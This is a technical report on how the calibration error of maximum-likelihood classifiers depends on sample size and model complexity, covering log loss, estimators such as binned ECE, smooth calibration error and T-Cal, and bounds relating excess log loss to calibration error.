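# How calibration error depends on sample size and model complexity in classifiers trained by maximum likelihood

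## Calibration, log loss and over-confidence

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. A weather service's 70% forecasts of rain, for example, are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they cover. Calibration also applies to probabilistic classifiers, which take an input such as an image, a patient's record or a piece of text and return a probability for each possible label. Most learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This procedure favours true probabilities, but many classifiers trained this way give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the frequencies warrant.

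### Maximum likelihood and log loss

In the binary case, the label Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the classifier f maps an input x to a number f(x) between 0 and 1. The true probability of the event given x is f∗(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). We cannot observe f∗, because a data set contains only inputs and labels.

Most classifiers first compute a logit z, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number, and then convert it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 about 0.88, and a logit of 4 about 0.98. In logistic regression, the logit is a weighted sum of the input features. In a neural network, it is the output of the last of many layers.

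The likelihood of a parameter setting is the product of the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the observed labels of all n training examples. Maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing the average log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the likelihood divided by n. Deep-learning papers mostly call this loss "cross-entropy". If a classifier predicts an event with probability p, its log loss on that example is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. For example, a prediction of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it does not.

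Now fix one input and write q for its true probability. The expected log loss of predicting p there, and its slope, are

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

L′(p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The expected loss falls as p rises towards q and increases once p passes q, so its only minimum is at p = q. When q = 0.8, for example, the expected loss is 0.500 for a prediction of 0.8, 0.545 for 0.9, and 0.929 for 0.99.

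A loss is proper if the true probability minimises its expectation, and strictly proper if only the true probability does. Log loss is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a general method of estimation, which is to choose a strictly proper score and optimise its average over the data. Maximum likelihood is the case that uses log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove that a strictly proper score, averaged over inputs and labels, is lowest only when the prediction matches the true conditional distribution at essentially every input. With unlimited data and complete freedom in choosing f, minimising log loss would therefore return f∗. A model's excess log loss is the amount by which its expected log loss on new data exceeds that of f∗, and it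 limits how large the model's calibration error can be.

Some natural-looking losses, unlike log loss, are not minimized in expectation by predicting the true probability. If an event has probability q = 0.8 and the model predicts p, the expected absolute error |Y − p| is 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 1. Training on absolute error would therefore push the model to predict the event with certainty, even though it fails to happen one time in five. This would be enough to explain over-confidence in a model trained on absolute error, but over-confidence under log loss needs another explanation.

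### Calibration error

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if E[Y | f(X) = p] = p for every value p that it outputs. The condition sorts inputs by the prediction they receive and compares, within each group, the prediction with the frequency of the event. The calibration error (CE) is the average absolute gap:

CE(f) = E | f(X) − E[Y | f(X)] |

Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for 1,000 inputs and the event happens for 820 of them. The observed frequency is 0.82, so the gap is 0.08. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because if 0.9 were right, the count would have a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of about 9.5. Suppose the classifier also outputs 0.6 for another 1,000 inputs, of which 630 are positive. That gap is 0.03 in the other direction. CE averages the absolute values of the gaps, so they don't cancel, and the estimate over all 2,000 predictions is 0.055. Real classifiers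 seldom output the same number twice, so people estimate CE by grouping similar predictions into bins (binned ECE) or use a related smoothed measure, the smooth calibration error (smCE).

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, define the calibration error at level p as p minus the actual frequency among inputs with that prediction. For p above 0.5, a positive value means over-confidence and a negative value means under-confidence, so the classifier in the example is over-confident at 0.9 and under-confident at 0.6. For p below 0.5, the meanings are reversed. A prediction of 0.1 for events that happen 18% of the time is over-confident, because it amounts to 90% confidence in a "no" that is right only 82% of the time.

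With more than two classes, calibration is usually defined for the top predicted class only. The network produces one logit per class, and the softmax function (exponentiate each logit, then divide by the sum) turns the logits into probabilities. The largest probability is the confidence, and "the top class was correct" replaces Y in the definitions above. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. This criterion does not check whether the probabilities of the other classes are accurate. A model that always outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes passes if the first class occurs 70% of the time, even if the other two occur 15% of the time each. Calibration of the whole vector of probabilities is called strong calibration, for instance in *All Models Are Miscalibrated,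 But Some Less So* (2025).

A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated while ignoring its input. Suppose half the inputs in a population have a true probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, so that the event happens 30% of the time overall. A classifier that always outputs 0.3 has a CE of exactly zero, because the event happens for 30% of the inputs given that output, but it can't tell one input from another. Weather forecasters call this predictor climatology, the long-run average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, the concentration of the forecast. Unlike CE, log loss differs between the constant classifier and f∗, which is also calibrated. The expected log loss is 0.611 for the constant classifier and 0.509 for f∗.

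A classifier can be accurate without being calibrated. If the true probability is 0.6 for every input, outputs of 0.51 and 0.999 lead to the same decision and the same error rate and differ only in calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* makes the general point that a classifier can reach the highest possible accuracy with arbitrarily bad calibration.

### Two other meanings of the word

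The theoretical literature also uses "calibrated" in two other senses, one of which describes losses. Minimising the number of classification mistakes directly is computationally hard, so training uses a more tractable surrogate loss. The surrogate is called "classification-calibrated" if driving it to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) studies this kind of calibration. It does not guarantee accurate probabilities. For example, the hinge loss of support vector machines is classification-calibrated in the binary case, but the score that minimises expected hinge loss is just +1 or −1, depending on which class is more likely.

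In the other sense, the word does concern probabilities, but the requirement is stricter. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration error" for the mean squared distance between f(X) and f∗(X). For the constant predictor above, this distance is 0.2² = 0.04, although its CE is zero. CE is never larger than the square root of the mean squared distance, so a model that approaches f∗ becomes calibrated, and an upper bound on the distance also gives one on CE. But a calibrated model may stay far from f∗, so a large distance does not imply a large CE.

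### Training data, new data and the model class

CE as defined above is a population quantity, an average over the whole data-generating distribution, so nobody can compute it exactly. Averaging over the training examples gives the training log loss and training calibration error, and averaging over fresh examples gives the test versions, which estimate the population values. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, name all three versions for smCE, and Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, define training and test versions of ECE.

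A model that has memorised its training labels and outputs only 0 or 1 is perfectly calibrated on the training set. On new data, its calibration error equals its error rate because it makes every prediction with full confidence.

The gap between training and test values depends on the number of examples, n, and the complexity of the model, measured most simply by the number of parameters, d. In one simulation, Bai and colleagues fit logistic regression with n = 2,000 and d = 100, so d/n is 0.05. Wu and colleagues plot a case with n = 1,000 and d = 2,000, where the model can fit any labelling of the training data. The number of parameters is a crude measure of complexity for deep networks. According to a review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, bounds based on the size of the weights can remain meaningful when parameters outnumber examples.

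A model class is well-specified if it contains f∗, and misspecified otherwise. Logistic regression is well-specified when the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. If the risk of a disease is high in infancy, falls, and rises again in old age, logistic regression on age alone is misspecified however much data it is trained on.

### Why log loss does not settle the matter

Training on log loss does not guarantee calibration, although the calculation with L(p) can suggest that it does. The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, presents logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss directly. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that this claim is false in general.

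Guo and colleagues had already measured over-confidence in neural networks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an old five-layer design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Bai and colleagues cite a WideResNet from the same work with 87% average confidence and 72% accuracy. Its calibration error is at least 0.15, because the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy cannot be smaller than the gap between their averages.

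*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) still describes modern networks as often miscalibrated, with a tendency to over-confidence, and *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) also describes networks as often poorly calibrated. But the direction of the error can reverse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found newer image models under-confident on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and a binned ECE of 0.094. These models were extensively pretrained and heavily regularised, so they are not a clean test of plain maximum likelihood, but they do show that large networks are not inherently over-confident.

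The calculation with L(p) took three things for granted: that the prediction at each input could take any value, that the expected loss was known, and that the minimisation reached the minimum. Real training violates all three. Jiao and colleagues set out the corresponding errors in a standard inequality, which for log loss reads, on average over training sets,

excess log loss ≤ approximation error + 2 × (largest gap between training and population loss) + optimisation error

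The approximation error is the excess loss of the best model in the class. The middle term uses the largest gap over all models in the class. The optimisation error is the difference between the trained model's training loss and the lowest training loss achievable in the class. The inequality concerns loss, and part of the excess loss may be unrelated to calibration, as the constant predictor shows. The inequality also does not give the direction of any miscalibration.

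Restricting the model class can cause miscalibration by itself. Błasiok and colleagues note that the model with the lowest log loss in a class may be far from calibrated even if the class contains perfectly calibrated models, because a miscalibrated model that separates the inputs better can have lower loss.

Finite data can cause over-confidence even in a well-specified model class, because the fitted parameters absorb some of the noise in the training labels. Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression with Gaussian inputs is over-confident at every predicted probability above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, the ratio of parameters to training examples, when that ratio is small. Their result holds for a correctly specified model with many more examples than parameters, so memorisation cannot fully explain over-confidence.

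Optimisation can stop too early or run too long. Stopping far short of the minimum may leave logits that a simple rescaling would improve. Running too long becomes a problem once a flexible model classifies every training example correctly, because, as Guo and colleagues explain, the training loss can still fall if confidence rises. Doubling a correct logit from 2 to 4 cuts the loss on that example from 0.127 to 0.018, and doubling all the logits changes no decision. On new data, the same doubling increases the loss on each mistake. In the inequality, this increase falls under the middle term, the gap between training and population loss, and not under optimisation error, which shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Stopping early can therefore help, even though it leaves some optimisation error. For well-specified logistic regression with more parameters than examples, Wu and colleagues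 proved that gradient descent with a well-chosen early stop approaches f∗ as n grows, while gradient descent run to convergence does not.

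## Measuring calibration error from a finite test set

Computing CE requires the frequency E[Y | f(X)], which we have to estimate from the test set. If a classifier has only a few distinct outputs, we can count how often the event occurs for each one. But most classifiers seldom repeat an output, so the test set usually has only one label for each prediction, which is too few to estimate a frequency. Pooling inputs with similar predictions works only if the frequency changes slowly as the prediction changes.

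Calibration error (CE) can change sharply when predictions barely move. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, a and b. The label is always 0 for a and always 1 for b. A model that predicts 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead predicts 0.499 for a and 0.501 for b, its CE rises from 0 to 0.499, because the label is always 0 when it predicts 0.499 and always 1 when it predicts 0.501. Each prediction moved by only 0.001, and the expected log loss fell from 0.693 to 0.691.

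### Binned ECE

The usual estimate starts from n test examples that played no part in training. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into B bins, often 15 of equal width, and sort the examples by their predictions. In each bin we compute the average prediction and the frequency of the event, take the absolute difference, and weight it by the bin's share of the examples:

binned ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | average prediction in bin b − frequency in bin b |

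Averaging inside a bin can hide miscalibration. Suppose half the examples in a bin get a prediction of 0.82 but have an event frequency of 88%, and the other half get 0.88 but have a frequency of 82%. Each half is off by 0.06, but the average prediction and the overall frequency are both 0.85, so the bin contributes nothing to binned ECE. With unlimited data, binned ECE can therefore fall below CE but never exceed it. The result can also depend on where the bins are placed. In the two-input example, an odd number of equal-width bins puts 0.499 and 0.501 together and gives a binned ECE of 0, while an even number separates them and gives about 0.5.

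Sampling noise works in the opposite direction, because an absolute value turns chance deviations of either sign into apparent error. Take a perfectly calibrated model and B bins with n/B examples each. If the labels have a typical standard deviation σ around their predictions, the gap in a bin has mean zero and standard deviation σ√(B/n). The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. So

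expected binned ECE ≈ √(2/π) × σ × √(B/n)

For predictions near 0.8, σ is 0.4. With 15 bins, the perfectly calibrated model then has an expected binned ECE of 0.039 at n = 1,000 and 0.0055 at n = 50,000. With 100 bins and n = 1,000, it rises to 0.10. Equal-width bins usually hold unequal numbers of examples, which makes the noise somewhat smaller.

Using more bins hides less of the calibration error but makes the estimate noisier. If the gap between observed frequency and predicted probability changes at a limited rate as the prediction varies, the error hidden by B bins is at most of order 1/B, and the best tradeoff is for B to grow like the cube root of the test set size n. Using 15 bins regardless of n is a convention. Błasiok and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

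We can also bound how far one binned ECE strays from the value that unlimited data would give with the same bins. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration Using Logits Transformations*, define these two quantities separately, one over the whole distribution and one over a sample. Call the unlimited-data value ECE_B, and suppose we fix the model and the bins before looking at the test set. Replacing one test example changes the binned ECE by at most 2/n. The bounded-differences inequality, a standard result on functions of independent examples, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

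| binned ECE − ECE_B | ≤ √(B/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

The term √(B/n) allows for the upward bias, and the other term allows for random variation in the test sample. With 15 bins and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.21 at n = 1,000 and 0.029 at n = 50,000. If we need only an upper limit on ECE_B, we can drop √(B/n), because the bias is upward, and add just √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) to the measured value. This term is 0.011 at n = 50,000. Neither limit applies to CE, because ECE_B omits calibration errors that cancel within a bin.

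### Distance from calibration and smooth calibration error

Błasiok and colleagues proposed a different target that does not jump. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = min E | f(X) − g(X) |, over all perfectly calibrated g

In the two-input example, dCE is at most 0.001 because the constant prediction 0.5 is calibrated and that close. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that moving the predictions by ε on average changes dCE by at most ε. CE is never smaller than dCE, because replacing each prediction with the outcome frequency among the inputs that receive it produces a calibrated model, and the average change is exactly CE.

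The difficulty with dCE is that it depends on the inputs as well as on the predictions and labels. Suppose a model predicts 0.49 for half the inputs and 0.51 for the other half, and the event happens for 51% of the first half and 49% of the second. These frequencies can arise in two ways:

- Every input in the first half has a true probability of 0.51, and every input in the second half has 0.49. The nearest calibrated model predicts 0.5 throughout, at a distance of 0.01.
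- In each half, 98% of the inputs are coin flips. The event is certain for the remaining 2% of the first half and impossible for the remaining 2% of the second. Swapping the predictions of these few inputs makes the model calibrated, and the average change is only 0.0004.

Predictions and labels have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no method that uses only predictions and labels can tell them apart. Methods that also use the inputs face computational and statistical limits. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing dCE exactly is NP-hard in general, and that estimating it to within ε requires at least on the order of √N/ε examples, where N is the number of possible inputs, which is extremely large for images.

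The smooth calibration error avoids these problems:

smCE(f) = max E[ h(f(X)) (Y − f(X)) ], over functions h with values in [−1, 1] and slope at most 1

Without the limit on the slope, smCE would equal CE, because the best h would be +1 wherever the event happens more often than predicted and −1 wherever it happens less often. With the limit, h can't change much between neighbouring predictions. In the two-input example, h can differ by at most 0.002 between 0.499 and 0.501, so smCE is about 0.0005.

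Błasiok and colleagues proved that smCE is within a factor of two of the smallest dCE consistent with the distribution of predictions and labels. They also proved that the largest consistent dCE is at most four times the square root of the smallest. Together these results give

smCE / 2 ≤ dCE ≤ 4 √(2 smCE)

The square root is unavoidable for any measure computed only from predictions and labels, as the example with 0.49 and 0.51 suggests. It makes the guarantee loose in practice, since an smCE of 0.001 is compatible with any distance from 0.0005 to 0.18.

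The slope limit also makes smCE easy to estimate. Without it, h could take any value at each test example. For a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are all slightly different but close to 0.8, h could then be +1 wherever the label is 1 and −1 wherever it is 0, and the estimated error would be about 0.32 however large the test set. Functions of limited slope cannot fit random labels this way. Their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs, is of order 1/√n. The smCE of a test set is therefore within order 1/√n of the population value, and computing it requires no choice of bins.

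To compute it, Futami and Nitanda write the maximisation as a linear program. For test predictions v_i and labels y_i, we choose weights ω_i between −1 and 1 to maximise the average of (y_i − v_i)ω_i, subject to |ω_i − ω_j| ≤ |v_i − v_j| for every pair. If we sort the predictions, we only need to impose this constraint on neighbours. A general-purpose solver still takes at least order n² time, but *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) gives an algorithm that takes order n log² n time.

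Błasiok and colleagues also correct binned ECE by adding the average bin width. With unlimited data, the sum is always an upper bound on dCE. Combined with the sampling limit above, this bound can be used to certify from a test set that a model is close to calibrated. The width of 15 equal bins is 0.067, so at n = 50,000 a perfectly calibrated model with σ = 0.4 would typically get a certified limit of about 0.083. With 100 bins the limit falls to about 0.035, even though the binned ECE itself is higher. They also recommend shifting all the bin edges by a random amount, so that the result does not depend on where one boundary falls.

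### Testing whether a model is calibrated

Testing whether the data contradict perfect calibration is a more modest goal than estimating CE. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies how large the calibration error must be for a test to detect it. It shows that if we assume only that the gap between frequency and prediction is a continuous function of the prediction, then for a calibration error of 0.1, every test with a false-alarm rate of α has a worst-case miss rate of at least 1 − α, whatever the sample size. Ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random with probability α would do as well. This is because the gap can alternate between positive and negative too quickly for a sample of any given size to reveal the pattern.

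Detection becomes possible if the gap is smooth. Lee and colleagues measure smoothness by a number s, where s = 1 means that the slope is limited and larger values mean smoother curves. With K classes, the smallest calibration error that a test can reliably detect is of order

n^(−2s / (4s + K − 1))

T-Cal achieves this rate, and no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For two classes and s = 1, the rate is n^(−2/5), so halving the smallest detectable calibration error takes 5.7 times as many examples. Halving the error of a simple average, which is of order n^(−1/2), takes four times as many.

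The test uses bins but removes the bias from noise. It squares the average residual Y − f(X) in each bin, then subtracts the terms in which a residual is multiplied by itself. The remaining terms are products of residuals from different examples, which average to zero if the model is calibrated. Since the smoothness is unknown in practice, an adaptive version runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and divides the permitted false-alarm rate among them. To set the thresholds, Lee and colleagues simulate the values a calibrated model would produce by drawing artificial labels from the model's own predicted probabilities and recomputing the statistic thousands of times.

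Their experiments on image classifiers show why a binned ECE is hard to interpret without its sample size. Three CIFAR-100 networks, recalibrated with Platt scaling and tested on 8,000 images, had 15-bin ECEs of 1.34%, 1.40% and 1.84%, and T-Cal rejected none of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Three ImageNet networks, recalibrated the same way and tested on 40,000 images, had almost the same ECEs, 1.41%, 1.58% and 1.90%, but T-Cal rejected all three. With σ = 0.4, the noise formula gives an ECE of about 1.4% for a calibrated model on the smaller test set and 0.6% on the larger. The CIFAR-100 values are thus roughly what chance alone would produce, while the ImageNet values are two to three times what chance would produce.

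Noise of this size matters little for unadjusted networks, whose calibration errors are large. The same CIFAR-100 networks had ECEs between 9% and 15% before recalibration, and T-Cal rejected the hypothesis of calibration for all of them. The noise does matter when researchers compare recalibration methods whose scores differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. A failure to reject is also weak evidence of calibration, since a larger test set might reverse the result.

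### Calibration error as the gain from recalibration

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates CE itself, but its estimates err on the low side. The method starts from the idea that a model is miscalibrated to the extent that applying some function to its predictions would improve their score. For log loss, the largest possible improvement is a calibration error measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. No single proper loss gives the absolute gap in CE, so the method uses a loss that changes with the prediction.

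In the binary case, we fit a recalibration function on one part of the test set and apply it to the rest. Each example in the rest contributes Y − f(X) if the function raises its prediction f(X), and f(X) − Y if the function lowers it. The estimate is the average contribution. For the classifier that outputs 0.9 when the event happens 82% of the time, a recalibration function that lowers 0.9 by any amount gives an average contribution of 0.08, the true gap, and one that mistakenly raises it gives −0.08.

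The estimate depends only on the direction of the correction, so even a crude recalibration function can work well. A wrong direction can only lower the expected estimate, which therefore never exceeds CE, provided the function is fitted and evaluated on different examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected estimate is zero, whereas binned ECE has a positive expectation. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator of CE exists. Their method can split the estimated error into over-confidence and under-confidence.

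To check the estimators' accuracy against a known CE, they took the predictions of 176 binary classifiers on real tabular data, fitted a realistic relationship between prediction and outcome frequency, and drew new labels from it. The median true CE was 0.012. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same examples, as binned ECE does, overestimated the CE on 69% to 98% of the draws. The V-ECE variants overestimated it on 13% to 34%, because they are lower bounds only in expectation, and the estimate from a particular test set can still exceed the true CE. The median ratio of the default V-ECE estimate to the true CE was 0.84.

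For binary CE, binned ECE with equal numbers of examples per bin was statistically tied with V-ECE in accuracy, and estimators that reuse the evaluation data ranked models better than V-ECE did. A low V-ECE can mean either that the model is well calibrated or that the recalibration function missed the miscalibration. Lee and colleagues' impossibility result implies that no method can remove this ambiguity without assuming some smoothness.

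### More than two classes

These difficulties grow quickly if we require the whole vector of probabilities to be calibrated. Dividing each of the K − 1 free probabilities into 15 intervals gives on the order of 15^(K−1) cells, or about 38 billion for ten classes, so almost every cell would be empty in any real test set. The detection rate in T-Cal also worsens as K grows. With s = 1, halving the smallest detectable error takes about 90 times as many examples for ten classes, and about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as many for a hundred.

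The top-class definition avoids this by reducing the problem to two outcomes, correct or incorrect. Lee and colleagues did the same in their experiments on image classifiers.

Another option is to weaken the measure of error. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*, note that under one natural distance, testing perfect calibration takes a number of examples exponential in K. They multiply the gap in each cell by the cell's probability and combine the results with an exponent p. Setting p = 1 adds them up, as binned ECE does, while larger values give more weight to the largest contributions. They show that for every p above 1, a number of examples polynomial in K is enough to recalibrate any given model to a small error. In the limit of large p, only the largest contribution counts, so cells with a probability below the target error ε can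 be ignored, and at most 1/ε cells remain. The drawback is that errors spread over many cells barely register. If a thousand cells each have probability 0.001 and a gap of 0.2, the total error is 0.2, but the largest contribution is only 0.0002.

V-ECE needs no cells, because any classification method can serve as the recalibration function. Berta and colleagues compared five estimators on 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, and V-ECE was the most accurate. Its median estimate was 72% of the true error summed over classes. The only earlier multiclass method in the comparison, which is based on kernel smoothing, overestimated the error on 99% of the draws.

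## How excess log loss limits calibration error

A model whose expected log loss is close to that of the true probabilities f∗ cannot be badly calibrated. For every model and every distribution of inputs and labels,

CE ≤ √(excess log loss / 2)

An excess log loss of 0.005 limits CE to 0.05, and an excess of 0.02 limits it to 0.10. The proof splits the excess loss into the part that comes from miscalibration and the rest. It then shows that if the miscalibration part is small, the gaps between predictions and frequencies must be small on average.

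### Splitting the excess loss

Fix one input again, with true probability q and prediction p. Predicting p instead of q raises the expected log loss by

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a binary event. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. As Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2024) point out in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, its average over inputs is the excess log loss:

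excess log loss = E KL(f∗(X), f(X))

Now let c = E[Y | f(X)], the frequency of the event among inputs that receive the same prediction as X. At a single input,

KL(f∗, f) − KL(f∗, c) = f∗ ln(c/f) + (1 − f∗) ln((1 − c)/(1 − f))

Average the right-hand side over all inputs with the same prediction. Within this group f and c are constant, so the logarithms don't change, and the average of f∗ is c. The right-hand side therefore averages to KL(c, f). Averaging over all the groups gives

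excess log loss = E KL(c, f) + E KL(f∗, c)

The first term is the calibration part, which is how much the loss would fall if we replaced each prediction with the actual frequency. The second term is the refinement loss, which remains because inputs with different true probabilities share a prediction. Neither term can be negative, and the equality is exact.

In the earlier population, half the inputs have a true probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.5. If a model predicts 0.4 for all of them, its excess log loss is 0.1233. The event happens 30% of the time, so c is 0.3 and CE is 0.1. Changing the prediction to 0.3 would reduce the loss by 0.0216, which is the calibration part. The other 0.1017 is refinement loss, which remains as long as the model gives every input the same prediction.

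The split holds for every proper loss. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) gives a short proof and credits the result to a 1983 paper by DeGroot and Fienberg. For squared error, squared differences replace the KL terms. The terminology varies between papers. In the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), "refinement loss" also includes the loss of f∗ itself, which no model can avoid. *Beyond calibration* (2022) excludes the loss of f∗ and calls the remainder "grouping loss", which is what this report calls refinement loss.

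### From the calibration part to CE

For binary outcomes, Pinsker's inequality states that KL(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)². We can prove it by comparing slopes as p varies. The slope of KL(q, p) is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), the same as that of the expected loss L(p), and the slope of 2(p − q)² is 4(p − q). Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, KL(q, p) rises at least as fast as 2(p − q)² as p moves away from q in either direction. Both functions are zero at p = q, so KL(q, p) is never less than 2(p − q)².

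Apply this to c and f and average over inputs. CE is the average of |f − c|, and an average absolute value never exceeds the square root of the average square. Hence

CE ≤ √(E (f − c)²) ≤ √(E KL(c, f) / 2) ≤ √(excess log loss / 2)

The last step discards the refinement loss, which can make the bound much weaker. In the example above, the calibration part alone gives an upper bound of 0.104 on CE, close to the true value of 0.1, while the full excess log loss gives 0.248.

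The other two steps can also lose accuracy:

- Pinsker's inequality is tightest for predictions near 0.5. For a small gap, KL(q, p) is about (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), which is 5.6(p − q)² at p = 0.9. The resulting limit on the gap is about 1.7 times too large there, and about 5 times too large at p = 0.99.
- Averaging squares gives extra weight to large gaps. If 1% of inputs have a gap of 0.5 and the rest have none, CE is 0.005, but the square root of the average square is 0.05.

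The bound can be almost exact. Suppose every label is a fair coin flip and the model always predicts 0.55. Its CE is 0.05, its excess log loss is 0.00503, and the bound is 0.0501. As the prediction approaches 0.5, the ratio of the bound to CE approaches 1, so no general bound in terms of excess log loss can improve on the square root or the constant.

The same bound holds for top-class calibration with more than two classes. Merging every class except the predicted one into a single outcome, "incorrect", cannot increase the KL divergence. The resulting binary problem therefore has no more excess log loss than the original, and the binary argument applies.

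A lower log loss tightens the bound but does not always reduce CE. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 benchmark and estimated the calibration and refinement parts of its validation loss throughout training. The two parts reached their minima at different times, and neither was at its minimum when the total loss was lowest.

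### Calibration within groups

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved a similar bound in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* for a stricter requirement, calibration within groups such as men and women. For a group attribute A, they compare f(X) with E[Y | f(X), A], the frequency of the event among members of the same group who receive the same prediction. The average absolute gap is at most

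4 √(excess log loss / κ)

Here the excess is relative to a predictor that knows both X and A, and κ is a constant that depends on the loss function. For log loss, the paper gives κ = 2/ln 2, or about 2.89, which is the value for base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, κ is 2. The theorem needs the factor of 4 because it also covers a second quantity, how much the outcome still depends on the group once we know the prediction. For calibration alone, the proof gives a factor of 1, so the bound is again √(excess log loss / 2).

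A small group can be much worse calibrated than the whole population. If the group makes up a share π of the population, its excess log loss can be as large as the population's excess log loss divided by π. The group's calibration error is therefore at most √(population excess log loss / (2π)). With a population excess of 0.005, the limit is 0.05 for the whole population but 0.22 for a group that makes up 5% of it.

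Liu and colleagues tested group calibration with logistic regression on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. When the features included gender and race, the predictions were nearly calibrated for both. Removing the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, presumably because the other features carry much of the same information. More training examples reduced both the log loss and the remaining dependence of the outcome on the group. Using fewer features or stronger regularisation increased both. These results agree with the theorem but do not test the size of the bound, because the excess loss is unknown.

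They also proved that no choice of learning algorithm avoids the square root for group calibration. In their construction, the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, and the true probability at each input is 1/2 + cos(a)/4, where a is the angle between the input and an unknown direction. A line through the centre divides the inputs into two groups. A linear model must estimate the unknown direction from n examples, and its estimate is typically off by an angle of order 1/√n.

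The fitted model makes each prediction at two points on the circle, which are mirror images across the estimated direction. If that direction is slightly wrong, the prediction is too high at one point and too low at the other. These errors largely cancel when we pool all inputs, but the two points often belong to different groups, and then the errors remain. With a probability that does not shrink as n grows, the group calibration error is at least of order 1/√n, while the excess loss is only of order 1/n.

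The proof uses squared error, but the same orders apply to log loss because KL(q, p) is between 2 and 16/3 times (p − q)² when predictions and true probabilities both lie between 1/4 and 3/4.

### Well-specified models with d parameters

To express the bound in terms of sample size, we need to know how quickly excess log loss falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. For a well-specified model with d parameters fitted by maximum likelihood, the classical result is that excess log loss is about d/(2n). Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) state the precise version in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*. As n grows with d fixed, the distribution of 2n times the excess log loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d.

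The expected log loss is approximately quadratic near the true parameters. Where it curves more steeply, an error in the parameters increases the loss more, but the data also determine the parameters more precisely. In a well-specified model, these two effects cancel. If we rescale the parameters so that the curvature is 1 in every direction, each estimate has a variance of about 1/n around its true value. The excess loss is half the squared error, so each parameter adds about 1/(2n) on average, and d parameters add about d/(2n). If the model is misspecified, the two effects need not cancel, and the limiting distribution is different.

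Putting d/(2n) into the bound gives

CE ≤ √(d / (4n))

For d = 100 and n = 10,000, the excess log loss is about 0.005 and the limit on CE is 0.05. These values vary little between training sets. Under the chi-squared distribution, the excess is below 0.0062 in 95% of them, which gives a limit of 0.056. In general, a limit of 0.05 requires 100 examples per parameter, and a limit of 0.01 requires 2,500.

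With a single parameter, the bound is close to the actual CE. Suppose we flip a fair coin n times and use the observed frequency of heads as the predicted probability for every later flip. The average CE is about 0.40/√n, and the bound is 0.50/√n. With many features, the bound is much looser because most of the excess is refinement loss. Bai and colleagues showed that CE then falls in proportion to d/n rather than √(d/n).

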